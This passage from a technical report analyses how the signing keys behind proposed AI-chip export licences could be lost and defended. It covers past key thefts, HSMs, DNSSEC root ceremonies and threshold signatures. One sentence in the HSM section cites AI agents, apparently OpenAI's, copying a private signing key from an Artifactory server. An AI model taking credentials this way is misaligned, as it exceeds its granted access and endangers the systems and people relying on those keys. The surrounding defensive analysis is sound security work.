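AMD had also chosen a key that was already public, an example from a document by the US standards agency NIST. Matrosov and Pagani therefore treat the case as another failure of key management. Alexander disagrees in *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list. He argues that the researchers seem to have had the key before they recognised it as NIST's example, so any other fixed key would have served them equally well. His argument is stronger, because each processor needs the CMAC key to check a signature, and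 someone who extracts it from one processor can use it against every other processor that shares it. Petrie's symmetric back-up circuits would carry a similar risk.

The flaw went back to AMD's first Zen processors, released in 2017, and the Google team reported it to AMD on 25 September 2024, according to 3DTested's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*. AMD had a fix about two and a half months later, but it was not enough on its own. Ubuntu's notice *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and states that a complete repair needs new firmware from each computer's manufacturer. A comparable mistake in Petrie's hardwired security blocks would be permanent, even if the authoriser kept its key safe.

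### What six discovered failures can show

The cases are better evidence of how keys are lost than of how often. In the five whose cause is known, keys were lost through ordinary weaknesses such as outdated web servers, keys stored among other files, and sample keys that nobody replaced. Nobody in those five cases worked out a private key from a public one. Repair took days where the key's owner controlled the machines that checked signatures, but where those machines belonged to customers it took much longer and was sometimes impossible.

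Some incidents also involved more than one type of loss. PKfail began with test keys in products, and one of those keys also leaked. Storm-0558 needed both a copied key and a faulty check to read government email. An authoriser that prepared for only one type of loss could still be compromised by a combination.

The six cases alone cannot give a failure rate, because that also requires a count of similar keys that were not lost. Suppose 100 comparable keys were in use for all 15 years from 2011 to 2025. Six losses would then mean a 0.4% chance of loss per key per year, or about 4% over ten years. With 10,000 such keys, the chances would be 0.004% per year and about 0.04% over ten years. The missing comparison is a list of long-lived signing keys with no known theft, showing how long each had been in use and how its owner had guarded it.

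A list of keys with no known compromise could still include stolen ones, as it would have with Microsoft's key until June 2023. Thefts by those who use a key sparingly, as an intelligence service might, are the least likely to appear in any collection of known cases. Counting only known losses therefore understates the rate, but studying only failures makes loss seem more common than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

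| Case | What the key controlled | How control was lost | Time until detection | Who detected it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Which websites browsers trusted | Service misused: intruder used active keys in an HSM | 9 days from the first false certificate; one missed certificate surfaced 40 days later | DigiNotar's own test, then a Gmail user | Browser makers withdrew trust; DigiNotar went bankrupt |
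| Nvidia, 2022 | Which drivers Windows would load | Key copied: Lapsus$ stole two signing certificates | Unclear; the group claimed a week of access | The thieves announced the breach; researchers found signed malware | Windows had to reject the certificates, because their expiry did not stop their use |
| MSI, 2023 | Which firmware computers would run | Key copied: ransomware gang stole and published keys | One to two months | Binarly, from the published files | New firmware keys possible; Boot Guard fingerprint fixed in hardware |
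| Microsoft, 2023 | Who could log in to email accounts | Key copied, by an unknown route; a faulty check widened its reach | One month from first known use; time since theft unknown | US State Department | Microsoft cancelled the key, corrected the check and replaced other keys in about ten days |
| PKfail, 2024 | Which software could start a computer | Test key left in products; one private key also leaked | 12 years from the first affected firmware | Binarly | New firmware from each manufacturer, installed by owners |
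| EntrySign, 2025 | Which microcode AMD processors accepted | Forgery: unsuitable digest function with a known key | About 7 years from the first affected processors | Google researchers | AMD's fix, plus new firmware from computer manufacturers |

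## What does a hardware security module protect?

A hardware security module (HSM) makes a key very hard to copy. It does much less to stop an intruder from using the key inside the module, as DigiNotar found in 2011. Petrie recommends certified HSMs against both the theft and the destruction of licensing keys, so an authoriser would probably buy several. How much they helped would depend on who could send them requests.

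### How a module creates and uses a key

An HSM is in effect a small computer in a sealed case. To create an ECDSA key pair, it generates the private number *d* inside the case, where nobody ever sees it, and exports only the public key, *Q*.

When a server needs a signature, it sends the HSM the condensed message *z*. The HSM checks that the caller has permission, picks the random number *k* and returns the signature (*r*, *s*). It must keep *k* secret as well as the private key *d*. Since *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*, anyone who learned *k* for a single signature could compute *d* = (*sk* − *z*)/*r*.

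Without a hardware security module (HSM), the private key usually sits in a file or in the server's memory, where an intruder who controls the server can copy it. OpenAI's agents took Artifactory's key this way. With an HSM, the same intruder could request signatures, but only until someone cut off their access. Diverted chips would then stop working when their licences ran out, though under Petrie's 2024 design the intruder might have stockpiled months' worth of licences.

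Many HSMs erase their keys when they detect tampering. This stops a thief who carries off the device from extracting the keys, but it also lets a saboteur destroy a licensing key by breaking open the case. An authoriser therefore needs backups of the key, however strong the case is.

### What the FIPS 140-3 levels require

The US and Canadian governments run a programme that tests HSMs and similar products against the FIPS 140-3 standard. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, it took effect in September 2019 and takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. FIPS 140-3 has four levels, and the table, based on atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019), covers the two areas that matter most to an authoriser.

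| Level | Control over operators | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separates roles, but need not check who is asking | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Checks the operator's role or identity | Opaque case that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | Checks each operator's individual identity | Strong case that detects and responds to the opening of covers and doors |
| 4 | Requires more than one proof of identity, such as a card and a PIN | Complete envelope that detects and responds to intrusion from any side |

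At level 2, a thief who opens the case leaves marks that staff may notice later. From level 3 upwards, the device reacts to being opened, so a governance key probably needs at least that level. Under NIST's *FIPS PUB 140-3*, the buyer must pick a level that suits the application and its surroundings.

No security level makes an HSM check whether a request is legitimate. Even a level 4 device will sign a false licence for anyone who presents the right credentials, so a higher level would not have protected DigiNotar.

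### The internet's root key

The best-documented example of an offline key protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn a web address into a numerical one. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that a computer can detect a forged one. The signatures form a chain that begins with a single root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates this key under rules in ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). ("KSK" stands for key signing key, the root key's technical name.)

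The operator keeps HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Staff use the root key at ceremonies, which normally take place four times a year, alternate between the sites and typically last about three hours, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the name for the functions the affiliate performs.) The computer that sends requests to the HSM is not connected to any network, so staff carry the requests to it on removable media.

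Using the key takes at least seven people in four roles:

- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together.
- Two safe controllers, each from a different pair, give access to the HSM and to the credentials that activate it.
- Three of seven "crypto officers" must bring the physical keys to their deposit boxes, which hold the credentials.

The crypto officers come from the wider internet community and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign, the American company that manages the next key down the chain. Their PIN adds no protection, because IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 on every smartcard. The security comes from the cards, the locked boxes and the need for several people to be in the room.

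ICANN puts the chance that enough insiders would collude at less than one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The figure is easy to check. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. The chance that at least one controller in a given pair is dishonest is 9.75%, and there are two pairs. If the administrator and the witness each have a 5% chance of being dishonest, the combined probability is

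0.0038 × 0.0975² × 0.05² ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one in 11 million. Larger pools of administrators and witnesses to recruit from would raise it.

The calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's. That is reasonable for petty crime but not for an intelligence service, which could recruit or threaten several people in one operation. If there were, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a government could compel the whole group, that risk alone would be a thousand times ICANN's limit. Both sites are also in the United States, and another country might not accept that for a key that could stop its chips.

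### What happens at a ceremony

Verisign holds a working key, called the zone signing key, which signs the root zone, the list at the top of the DNS. The root key mainly certifies this working key. At each ceremony, the root key signs nine sets of public keys for the coming quarter. Each signature is valid for up to 21 days, and Verisign moves to the next set about every ten days, so the validity periods overlap.

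Before loading Verisign's request, staff confirm its digest with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call. An intruder who altered the request on its way to the ceremony would also have to deceive the people confirming the digest. The rules also limit the root key to signing these key sets and producing a signature that proves possession of the key.

The latest ceremony took place in Culpeper on 12 November 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the script with the participants' notes, the signing computer's operating system, and the logs from the computer and the HSM. Staff ran the signing software four times instead of once to cover several fallback plans, because the operator was replacing the root key. SK-NIC's *Key Signing Key (KSK) Rollover 2026* (2026) gives 11 October as the scheduled date for the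 new key's first use.

Staff examine the logs after every ceremony and store a copy off-site. An independent accounting firm audits the operation every year. Recording the ceremonies cannot stop seven conspirators who meet in secret, but they would also have to defeat the door logs and the cameras in the safe room.

An authoriser could publish nearly as much. If its root key signed only certificates for issuing keys, the footage would not reveal which companies held licences or how many chips they had.

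### How the backups work

At the ceremony where IANA creates a root key, staff make two encrypted copies for each site, on smartcards or backup HSMs, and seal them in numbered, tamper-evident bags. IANA forbids using the key until every copy has reached its site. If staff lose track of a copy on the way, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. The rule addresses interception in transit, which GCHQ used to collect SIM keys without the senders noticing.

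A second key encrypts the copies of the root key, and the operator splits this second key among seven "recovery key share holders". Any five of them can rebuild it, even if the other two shares are lost. The holders keep their shares in different parts of the world and must prove every year that they still have them. To rebuild the root key elsewhere, a thief would need five of these holders and three insiders who could reach the encrypted copies.

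This arrangement reduces but does not remove the conflict between having too few backups and too many. The operator also needs a plan for when people cannot travel. In April 2020 it changed its policy to allow signing further ahead than usual if a future ceremony might be impossible. Staff keep the extra signatures in secure storage until Verisign needs them. An authoriser using Petrie's 2024 design could store emergency licences in the same way, though anyone who stole them could run the chips named in them.

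The root key's operator has also had to plan for its HSMs wearing out, because they contain a battery that staff cannot replace on site. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) reported that the maker of Verisign's HSMs was ending support for them and that Verisign would move to another company's product. The root key's operator has also adopted that second company's HSMs, and the two makers' devices use different backup methods. NIST scheduled all certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list in September 2026, though existing systems may keep using devices certified under it.

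Verisign creates a new working key every quarter, so it can create the next one on a new device. An authoriser whose public key is hardwired into chips would need the same private key for as long as the chips remained in use. Before creating that key, the authoriser should make sure it can move the key to another maker's HSM without exposing it.

### Getting signatures without taking the key

An intruder who can send requests that an HSM accepts can obtain valid signatures without taking the key. An offline root key is hard to misuse in this way because several people handle every request. A licensing service that runs all day answers requests with nobody present, so it needs other defences.

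**A request policy** limits what the HSM will sign. For example, the HSM could refuse to sign a licence for any chip not on an approved list. Some HSMs can run a customer's own checking program inside the protected case. If the check runs on the licensing server instead, an intruder who controls the server can switch it off.

Petrie's two designs differ in whether an HSM could identify the chip being licensed. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), each licence identifies a particular chip, so an HSM could look the chip up. In the main 2025 design, each block sends only a random nonce, which carries no information about the chip it came from. The HSM therefore could not detect an intruder who submitted nonces from diverted chips and claimed that they came from an approved data centre.

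Petrie describes an alternative block that could solve this problem, although he proposes it to avoid relying on random number generators. Its nonce combines a permanent block number with a counter. An HSM with a list of approved chips' block numbers could reject all others, and a licence for an approved block would not work on a diverted one. However, the block must permanently record each licence it uses. For daily licences over five years, Petrie allows 2,000 one-time memory bits per block.

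**A rate limit** caps the number of signatures in a given period. It works much better when normal demand is small. Suppose a million chips use the 2024 design, each needs a new licence about every eight days, and the HSM allows 20% more signatures than normal demand. An intruder could obtain about 26,000 extra signatures a day. Stockpiling half a year's licences for 20,000 diverted chips would take more than 18 days, compared with the eight minutes calculated earlier for a service without a limit.

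In the 2025 design, the same 20% margin would be far too large. If each chip needed 2,000 signatures a day, as in Petrie's figures, the margin would be enough to run 200,000 diverted chips. The 20,000 diverted chips in the earlier example would add only 2% to normal demand, and a small change in lawful use could hide that increase.

**Separate approval** means that the people or machines that request licences cannot also decide who qualifies for them. A different team could sign the list of approved chips with its own offline key, and the HSM would accept only a list with that signature. The team could not approve two billion licences a day, but if owners registered chips in groups of 10,000, it could approve a million chips with a hundred decisions. An intruder in the licensing server would then have to deceive the approval team as well.

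**Independent logs** would help the authoriser measure misuse, though they would not prevent it. DigiNotar had no such logs and could never list all its false certificates. An authoriser should send the HSM's records immediately to a machine that the licensing staff cannot change. Other staff could then compare the number of signatures with the number of approved requests.

The policy and the approved list are the most useful of these defences, because they can stop a false licence before anyone uses it. But they require more software inside or next to the HSM, and that software could contain mistakes or need updates. Staff should treat changing the policy as seriously as using the root key.

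### Flaws in certified devices

An HSM can also fail to keep its key secret. Two flaws in security chips made by the German company Infineon illustrate the risk to a governance key.

In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how certain chips generated keys for RSA, another signature method. For some common key lengths, an attacker with enough computing power could work out the private key from the public key alone. Estonia had to replace the certificates on hundreds of thousands of national identity cards. Affected chips had passed official security certification.

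If an authoriser's HSM had a flaw like this, guards, safes and cameras would make no difference, because the thief would never need to approach it. Every chip the authoriser controls contains the public key, so the thief could buy one chip and start from the key in it. The authoriser could generate a sound key on a better device, but chips with the old public key hardwired would keep accepting licences from the thief.

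In 2024, the French security firm NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw that affected ECDSA and had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. Someone with specialised equipment and physical access to an affected device could extract the device's private key. Affected products included older YubiKey 5 security keys, small devices that people use to log in. Their maker could not update the ones already sold.

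An attacker must get hold of the device to exploit a flaw like EUCLEAK, so such a flaw would be less dangerous to a well-guarded authoriser than one like ROCA. The most likely thieves would be a courier carrying a backup or an employee with time alone in the safe room. Sealed bags and a rule that nobody enters the room alone would therefore still be useful if the device's own protection failed.

These flaws were in small chips for cards, login devices and similar products, so they are not evidence that the larger HSMs that certificate authorities keep in data centres have similar flaws. They do show that certification can miss a serious flaw for years. An authoriser that stored its only governance key in one model of HSM would be relying on a single manufacturer's work, however many officers it took to activate the device.

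### Signing two billion licences a day

Petrie's figures imply a load of two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Petrie chose them to calculate the chance of a repeated nonce, not to plan a signing service, but they still give a sense of the equipment required. If one HSM could make 10,000 signatures a second, an illustrative speed, the service would need three running constantly, plus spares for failures and busy periods.

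Demand for licences could surge after a power cut, because a chip in this design loses its allowance whenever it loses power. If a cut stopped 100,000 chips at one site, they would need 100 million new licences before they could all restart. With spare capacity of 23,000 signatures a second, the service would take about 72 minutes to issue them.

Staff could not sign the next quarter's licences in advance at a ceremony, as DNS staff do with the next quarter's key sets. In a three-hour ceremony, the same illustrative HSM would make 108 million signatures, enough for about 78 minutes of normal operation. A faster HSM would not solve the problem, because the licences depend on nonces that the chips have not yet generated.

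The authoriser could reduce the load by making licences last longer or by using one signature for a whole chip. The table shows the effect for a million chips that never lose power.

| What one signature covers | How long a licence lasts | Signatures a day | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | Half a day | 2 billion | 23,000 |
| One block | 7 days | 143 million | 1,650 |
| One block | 90 days | 11 million | 130 |
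| One chip | Half a day | 2 million | 23 |
| One chip | 7 days | 143,000 | 1.7 |
| One chip | 90 days | 11,000 | 0.13 |

The 2024 design already uses one signature per chip. The 2025 design would need a change to do the same, since each of its blocks requires a signature on its own nonce. One option, which Petrie does not propose, is a hash tree. The authoriser would compute a digest of each nonce, combine the digests in pairs repeatedly until one remained, and sign only that one. Each block would receive the signature and one neighbouring digest for each level of the tree, and would use them to confirm that its own nonce was included.

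A tree for 1,000 blocks has ten levels, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With 32-byte digests, each block would need 320 bytes in addition to the signature. The blocks would still check their licences independently, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them. Every block would also need a circuit for computing digests, if it does not already have one.

The same method could cover far more than one chip. A tree with 30 levels has room for more than a billion nonces, enough for every block on a million chips, so two signatures a day could in principle replace two billion. An offline key would still be impractical, because someone would have to gather the nonces and take them to the vault twice a day, and a chip that restarted in between would have to wait. The authoriser needs an online key mainly because chips need prompt answers, rather than because they need so many signatures.

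### An online issuing key beneath an offline root

The DNS already divides signing between an online key and an offline one. Verisign's zone signing key, which it keeps in an HSM, signs the root zone every day, while the root key is used only at key signing ceremonies. *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023) explains that replacing the root key is difficult because every computer that checks DNSSEC signatures must update its copy of the public key. Verisign can easily replace the zone signing key and does so every three months.

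An authoriser could separate its root and issuing keys in the same way. A security block could use one circuit to check both the issuing key's certificate and the licence, though the block would need some extra memory. One certificate would serve every chip, so the root key might sign only a few times a year.

If an HSM failed, the root key could certify a new issuing key, so the authoriser would not need to keep backup copies of its issuing keys that a thief might find. An emergency DNS ceremony can take place with as little as 48 hours' notice, but that could still mean a long outage for chips on half-day licences. The authoriser should therefore certify a spare issuing key in advance and keep it in an HSM at another site.

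Losing the root key would not stop the chips immediately either. ICANN schedules its ceremonies so that Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures if staff came to use the root key and found it missing. An authoriser could likewise keep issuing licences while it decided what to do about the root. ICANN also bars anyone who helps control the root key from helping control Verisign's, to make it less likely that one conspiracy captures both.

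DNS certificates for the working key expire within 21 days, and the computers that check them have access to the current date. AI chips may lack this advantage, because the blocks in Petrie's design do not track the date.

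## Does splitting a key among several holders remove the single point of failure?

An HSM keeps the whole key in one device, so a flaw in that device or corruption in the organisation that runs it can still expose the key. If several holders each have only a part, a thief has to compromise several of them. Petrie recommends such a quorum as a defence against theft, with independent parties having to cooperate to use the licensing keys.

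Splitting a key makes theft much less likely if the holders are independent, but it does not protect against a failure in something they all share. Two of the largest cryptocurrency thefts were from systems that required several signatures. In one, a single company controlled most of the keys, and in the other, the signers' screens showed a false transaction.

### Secret sharing, multisignature and threshold signatures

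Shamir secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key into *n* shares so that any *t* of them can rebuild it. It works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The holders receive its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can redraw the line and find its height at zero, which is the key. Holders 1 and 2, for example, compute 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at zero.

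In general, the dealer hides the private key *d* in a random polynomial *f* of degree *t* − 1, with *f*(0) = *d*, and gives holder *i* the share *d*ᵢ = *f*(*i*). Any *t* holders can recover *d* by multiplying each share by a public weight λᵢ and adding the results. (The weight is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other holders *j* taking part. Real schemes use modular arithmetic, as ECDSA does.)

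Secret sharing requires no changes to the chip, because the chip still checks one signature against one public key. But signing anything requires rebuilding the key on a single machine, where an intruder could copy it. Secret sharing therefore suits rarely restored backups, such as those of the DNS root key, better than a key in daily use.

With a multisignature, each holder has a separate, complete key pair. The chip stores all *n* public keys and accepts a licence only if at least *t* holders have signed it. The holders never have to combine secrets, but the chip must store more keys and check more signatures. Five ECDSA public keys would take 320 bytes in each of Petrie's security blocks. A block could check three signatures in turn with the same circuit, but this would take three times as long, and Petrie's illustrative two billion signatures a day would become six billion.

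A threshold signature combines features of both. The holders have shares of a single key, but each uses their share to compute part of a signature. The parts form one ordinary signature without anyone rebuilding the key.

| Method | Where the whole key exists | Public keys on the chip | Signatures the chip checks | Can the holders change later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | On the signing machine, at each use | 1 | 1 | Yes, with new shares |
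| Multisignature | There is no common key | *n* | *t* | Only if the chip can accept new public keys |
| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the holders generate it jointly | 1 | 1 | Yes, with new shares |

The last column matters most for a chip with hardwired public keys. If two of five multisignature holders closed down and destroyed their keys, a chip that required three signatures would need signatures from all three remaining holders for the rest of its life.

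### How FROST makes one signature from several shares

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) specifies a widely known threshold method. The document represents the consensus of an internet research group but is not an official standard.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which use the same kind of key pair as ECDSA, with *Q* = *dG*. A single signer picks a random number *k*, computes the point *R* = *kG*, and hashes *R*, *Q* and the message to get a number *c*. The signature is *R* and *s* = *k* + *cd*, and anyone can check that *sG* = *R* + *cQ*. Since *c* is public, several people can each compute part of *s* and add the parts together.

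FROST does this in two rounds, usually with a coordinator who passes messages between the holders:

1. Each holder *i* picks two secret random numbers, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and sends the coordinator the points *a*ᵢ*G* and *b*ᵢ*G*.
2. The coordinator sends every holder the message and the full list of points. Each holder hashes these, together with the public key and the holder's own number, to get a binding factor ρᵢ. The holders can all compute *R*, which is the sum of the points *a*ᵢ*G* + ρᵢ*b*ᵢ*G*, and then *c*. Holder *i* returns *s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + ρᵢ*b*ᵢ + *c*λᵢ*d*ᵢ.

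The coordinator adds up the replies. The terms λᵢ*d*ᵢ sum to *d*, so the total is *k* + *cd*, where the holders' random numbers combine to form *k*. A chip would check the result exactly as it would check a signature from a single signer. The binding factors tie each reply to one message and one set of signers, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier, similar schemes.

A thief who controls the coordinator and *t* − 1 holders still cannot forge a signature. But one misbehaving participant can make a signing attempt fail by returning a wrong number or not replying. The coordinator can identify whoever sent a wrong number and try again without them. Connolly and colleagues mention ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST and completes signatures despite such disruption.

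The simplest way to set up FROST briefly brings back the single point of failure. A trusted dealer generates the whole key, distributes the shares and deletes the original. If an intruder copies the key before the dealer deletes it, splitting it gives no protection against that intruder. The holders can avoid this with distributed key generation, in which they create the shares together and nobody ever has the whole key. RFC 9591 allows for this but does not specify how to do it. An authoriser that planned to hardwire the public key should insist on distributed key generation, because the chips would depend on that one set-up session for their entire lives.

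FROST would not work with Petrie's main 2025 design as written, because his blocks check ECDSA signatures. The blocks would need a circuit for Schnorr signatures, or the holders would need a threshold version of ECDSA. Threshold ECDSA is harder to build because *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*, so the holders must multiply two secrets, *d* and 1/*k*, without anyone learning either. That takes additional cryptography, and in 2023 researchers found serious flaws in software that used it.

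### How much safer three of five is

Suppose a thief has a probability *p* of compromising any given holder in a year, and that each compromise is independent of the others. The probability that the thief gets at least *t* of the *n* shares is

P(theft) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *t* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders from *n*. If *p* is 5%, an illustrative figure, a three-of-five arrangement has a 0.12% chance of theft, about one forty-third of the risk with a single holder.

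The same formula gives the chance that the holders cannot sign, which happens when at least *n* − *t* + 1 of them are unavailable. The table uses an assumed 5% chance that each holder is unavailable when needed. It also shows the effect of a 1% chance each year that one flaw exposes every share.

| Shares needed | Theft, independent holders | Theft, with a 1% shared flaw | Too few holders available |
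|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 1.7% | 0.73% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 23% |

Requiring all five holders to sign makes it almost impossible to steal the key through independent thefts of the shares, but signing fails 23% of the time. If one holder permanently loses their share, nobody can sign again. If the chips rely on licences that expire, every chip would eventually stop.

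The shared flaw raises the three-of-five risk from 0.12% to 1.1%, and requiring four of five signatures then barely lowers it. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would cut the risk to about 0.6%. An authoriser with three-of-five signing should therefore spend any additional money on making the holders more different from one another rather than on recruiting more of them. The formula doesn't account for holders who conspire.

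The risk to a split key also grows over time if the shares never change, because a thief could compromise one holder this year and another three years later. If each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised each year, the chance that a given holder is compromised within ten years is 40%, and the chance that the thief collects three of the five shares in that time is 32%.

The holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares. In the earlier example, they could add a random line that passes through zero, such as *y* = 2*x*, so that the shares 10, 13 and 16 become 12, 17 and 22. The new shares still give the key, since 2 × 12 − 17 = 7, but an old share combined with a new one gives the wrong answer. If the holders refreshed their shares and removed any intruder every year, the ten-year risk would fall from 32% to 1.2% without the shared flaw, and would be about 11% with it. Refreshing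 doesn't change the public key, so it works even for chips that can never accept a new one. Every holder must destroy the old share, though, or a thief could still collect a full set from the same year.

### Ronin: nine keys, but not nine holders

Ronin is a cryptocurrency network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, a system that released funds when five of nine validators signed a withdrawal. On 23 March 2022 attackers obtained five signatures and took cryptocurrency worth about $620 million. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

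The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators, so a break-in at one company gave the attackers four keys. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a surge in traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attackers used it. The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw money.

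If all nine validators had been independent, each with a 5% chance of compromise, the formula would put the risk of losing five keys at 0.003%. But Sky Mavis could produce five signatures, so the risk was at least that of a break-in at Sky Mavis. On the same assumption that is 5%, about 1,500 times higher. The forgotten permission explains only part of the difference. Without it, the attackers would have needed one more validator after breaking into Sky Mavis, and the risk would still have been about 1.1%.

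Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight of nine. An authoriser could face the same problem if, for example, a chipmaker, its cloud subsidiary and a contractor each held a share but used the same log-in system. The authoriser should count the organisations and systems a thief would have to break into, and recount whenever one holder gains permission to act for another.

### Bybit: genuine signatures on a false transaction

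On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft known. The FBI blamed North Korea. The money was in a multisignature wallet that needed several people's approval. The thieves took it without stealing the keys, which the signers kept on separate hardware devices.

Instead, the thieves compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the web interface Bybit used to prepare transactions. They planted code targeting Bybit's wallet in the interface. The signers' screens showed a routine transfer, but their devices signed a change to the wallet's program that gave the thieves control. Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, later said he had not fully checked the details on his device.

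A threshold signature would have failed in the same way, because every signer relied on the same display. This was the shared flaw listed in the table. Adding signers would have helped only if one of them had checked the transaction without using that display.

Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders validate what they sign, so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". How well the holders of a licensing key could do this depends on the chip's design. Under Petrie's 2024 firmware design, every holder could look up the chip in their own copy of the approved list. Under the main 2025 design, five holders in five countries would all sign random nonces that contain no information about the chip, so an intruder in the licensing server could deceive all five at once.

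A root key is easier to protect this way because it rarely signs anything. Each holder could decode the certificate on an offline device, using software written by a different team, and compare its digest with the other holders by phone. An issuing key signs too often for people to do this, so each holder's machine would need its own policy for which requests to sign.

### The 2023 flaws in threshold-signing software

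In August 2023 Fireblocks, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, disclosed a group of flaws it called BitForge. The flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers and projects that used threshold versions of ECDSA. An attacker who controlled one party to the signing could extract the entire private key.

In one group of wallets, the software did not check that a number each party supplied during set-up had the right mathematical form. An attacker could supply a specially constructed number and learn a little more of the key with each signature, in some cases recovering the whole key after 16 signatures. In another group, the software carried on after failed signing attempts when it should have stopped. Each failure leaked some information about the key, and a few hundred failures were enough to reveal it.

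The same month, researchers from the security firm Verichains presented TSSHOCK, a set of attacks that also targeted threshold ECDSA software. A single malicious participant could recover the key after a few signatures, without alerting the others.

Flaws of this kind can make a split key less safe than a whole one. If a flaw in a three-of-five scheme lets any one holder extract the key, a thief needs to compromise only the weakest holder instead of three. If each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of theft is 23%, compared with 5% for a single holder. Splitting the key can still be worthwhile. If there were a 10% chance that the software had such a flaw and that thieves knew of it, the overall risk of theft would be about 2.4%. That risk would exceed the single holder's 5% only if the chance of a flaw known to thieves were above about 22%.

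Multisignature avoids this danger because the holders never compute anything together. Each one signs with ordinary software, and a flaw in one holder's software exposes only that holder's key. For a root key that signs a few certificates a year, this protection may justify storing the extra public keys on the chip.

### NIST's threshold project and quantum computers

NIST is collecting threshold schemes for public examination. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires that if a scheme produces signatures of a type NIST already specifies, those signatures must pass the standard's ordinary check. A chip that checks standard signatures would therefore not need to change if its authoriser later adopted one of these schemes. But an authoriser that started with a whole key and split it afterwards could not be sure that no complete copy remained.

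The call also distinguishes two numbers that the calculations above treat as one. The corruption threshold is the largest number of holders a thief can control without breaking the scheme's security, and the participation threshold is the number who must take part to sign. In FROST the participation threshold is one more than the corruption threshold, but some schemes need more participants than that, so an authoriser should calculate the risks of theft and of failed signing separately.

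Each team must prove its scheme secure against participants who break the rules. It must also discuss how to recover from an attacker who compromises holders one after another, but need not supply a recovery method. The required analysis covers the scheme's logical design, while Brandão and Peralta say only that comments on the security of implementation and deployment are "welcome". Teams must also submit open-source code, which should give outsiders a chance to find mistakes like those of 2023. However, a NIST submission would not in itself show that an authoriser's own software was safe.

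The work is at an early stage. NIST held three rounds of preview talks in 2026, covering 60 preliminary write-ups on signatures and other kinds of cryptography. By late November it had not confirmed deadlines for the full submissions. The results will inform later recommendations, so an authoriser choosing a scheme in the next year or two would have no finished NIST standard to follow.

A large enough quantum computer could compute the private key *d* from the public key *Q*, which would break FROST and threshold ECDSA along with their single-holder versions. Splitting the key would not help, because the thief would need only *Q*. A chip with a long working life might need a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, but the keys for such methods are awkward to split.

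ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard, discards trial signatures that might reveal something about the key and starts again. It needs about four to five attempts on average, depending on the key size. Holders of a split key would have to carry out this test together without exposing the rejected attempts. NIST lists three teams working on split-key, or threshold, versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS) and one, ATMACA, working on FALCON, another quantum-resistant method.

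Hash-based signatures rest on simpler assumptions, because their security depends only on hash functions. But Brandão and Peralta do not expect anyone to find an efficient way to split signing under the existing standards among an arbitrary number of holders who each store little data. Two teams, Haystack and TALH, have still submitted previews on hash-based signatures.

An authoriser that wanted quantum resistance now could use a multisignature, which works with any signature method. SLH-DSA, a hash-based standard, has 32-byte public keys in its smallest versions, so five would fit easily on a chip. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. Three signatures would add about 24 kilobytes to an occasional root certificate, which is manageable, but if each of a thousand blocks needed three, they would total about 24 megabytes every time a chip renewed its licences.

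### Different thresholds for licensing and disabling

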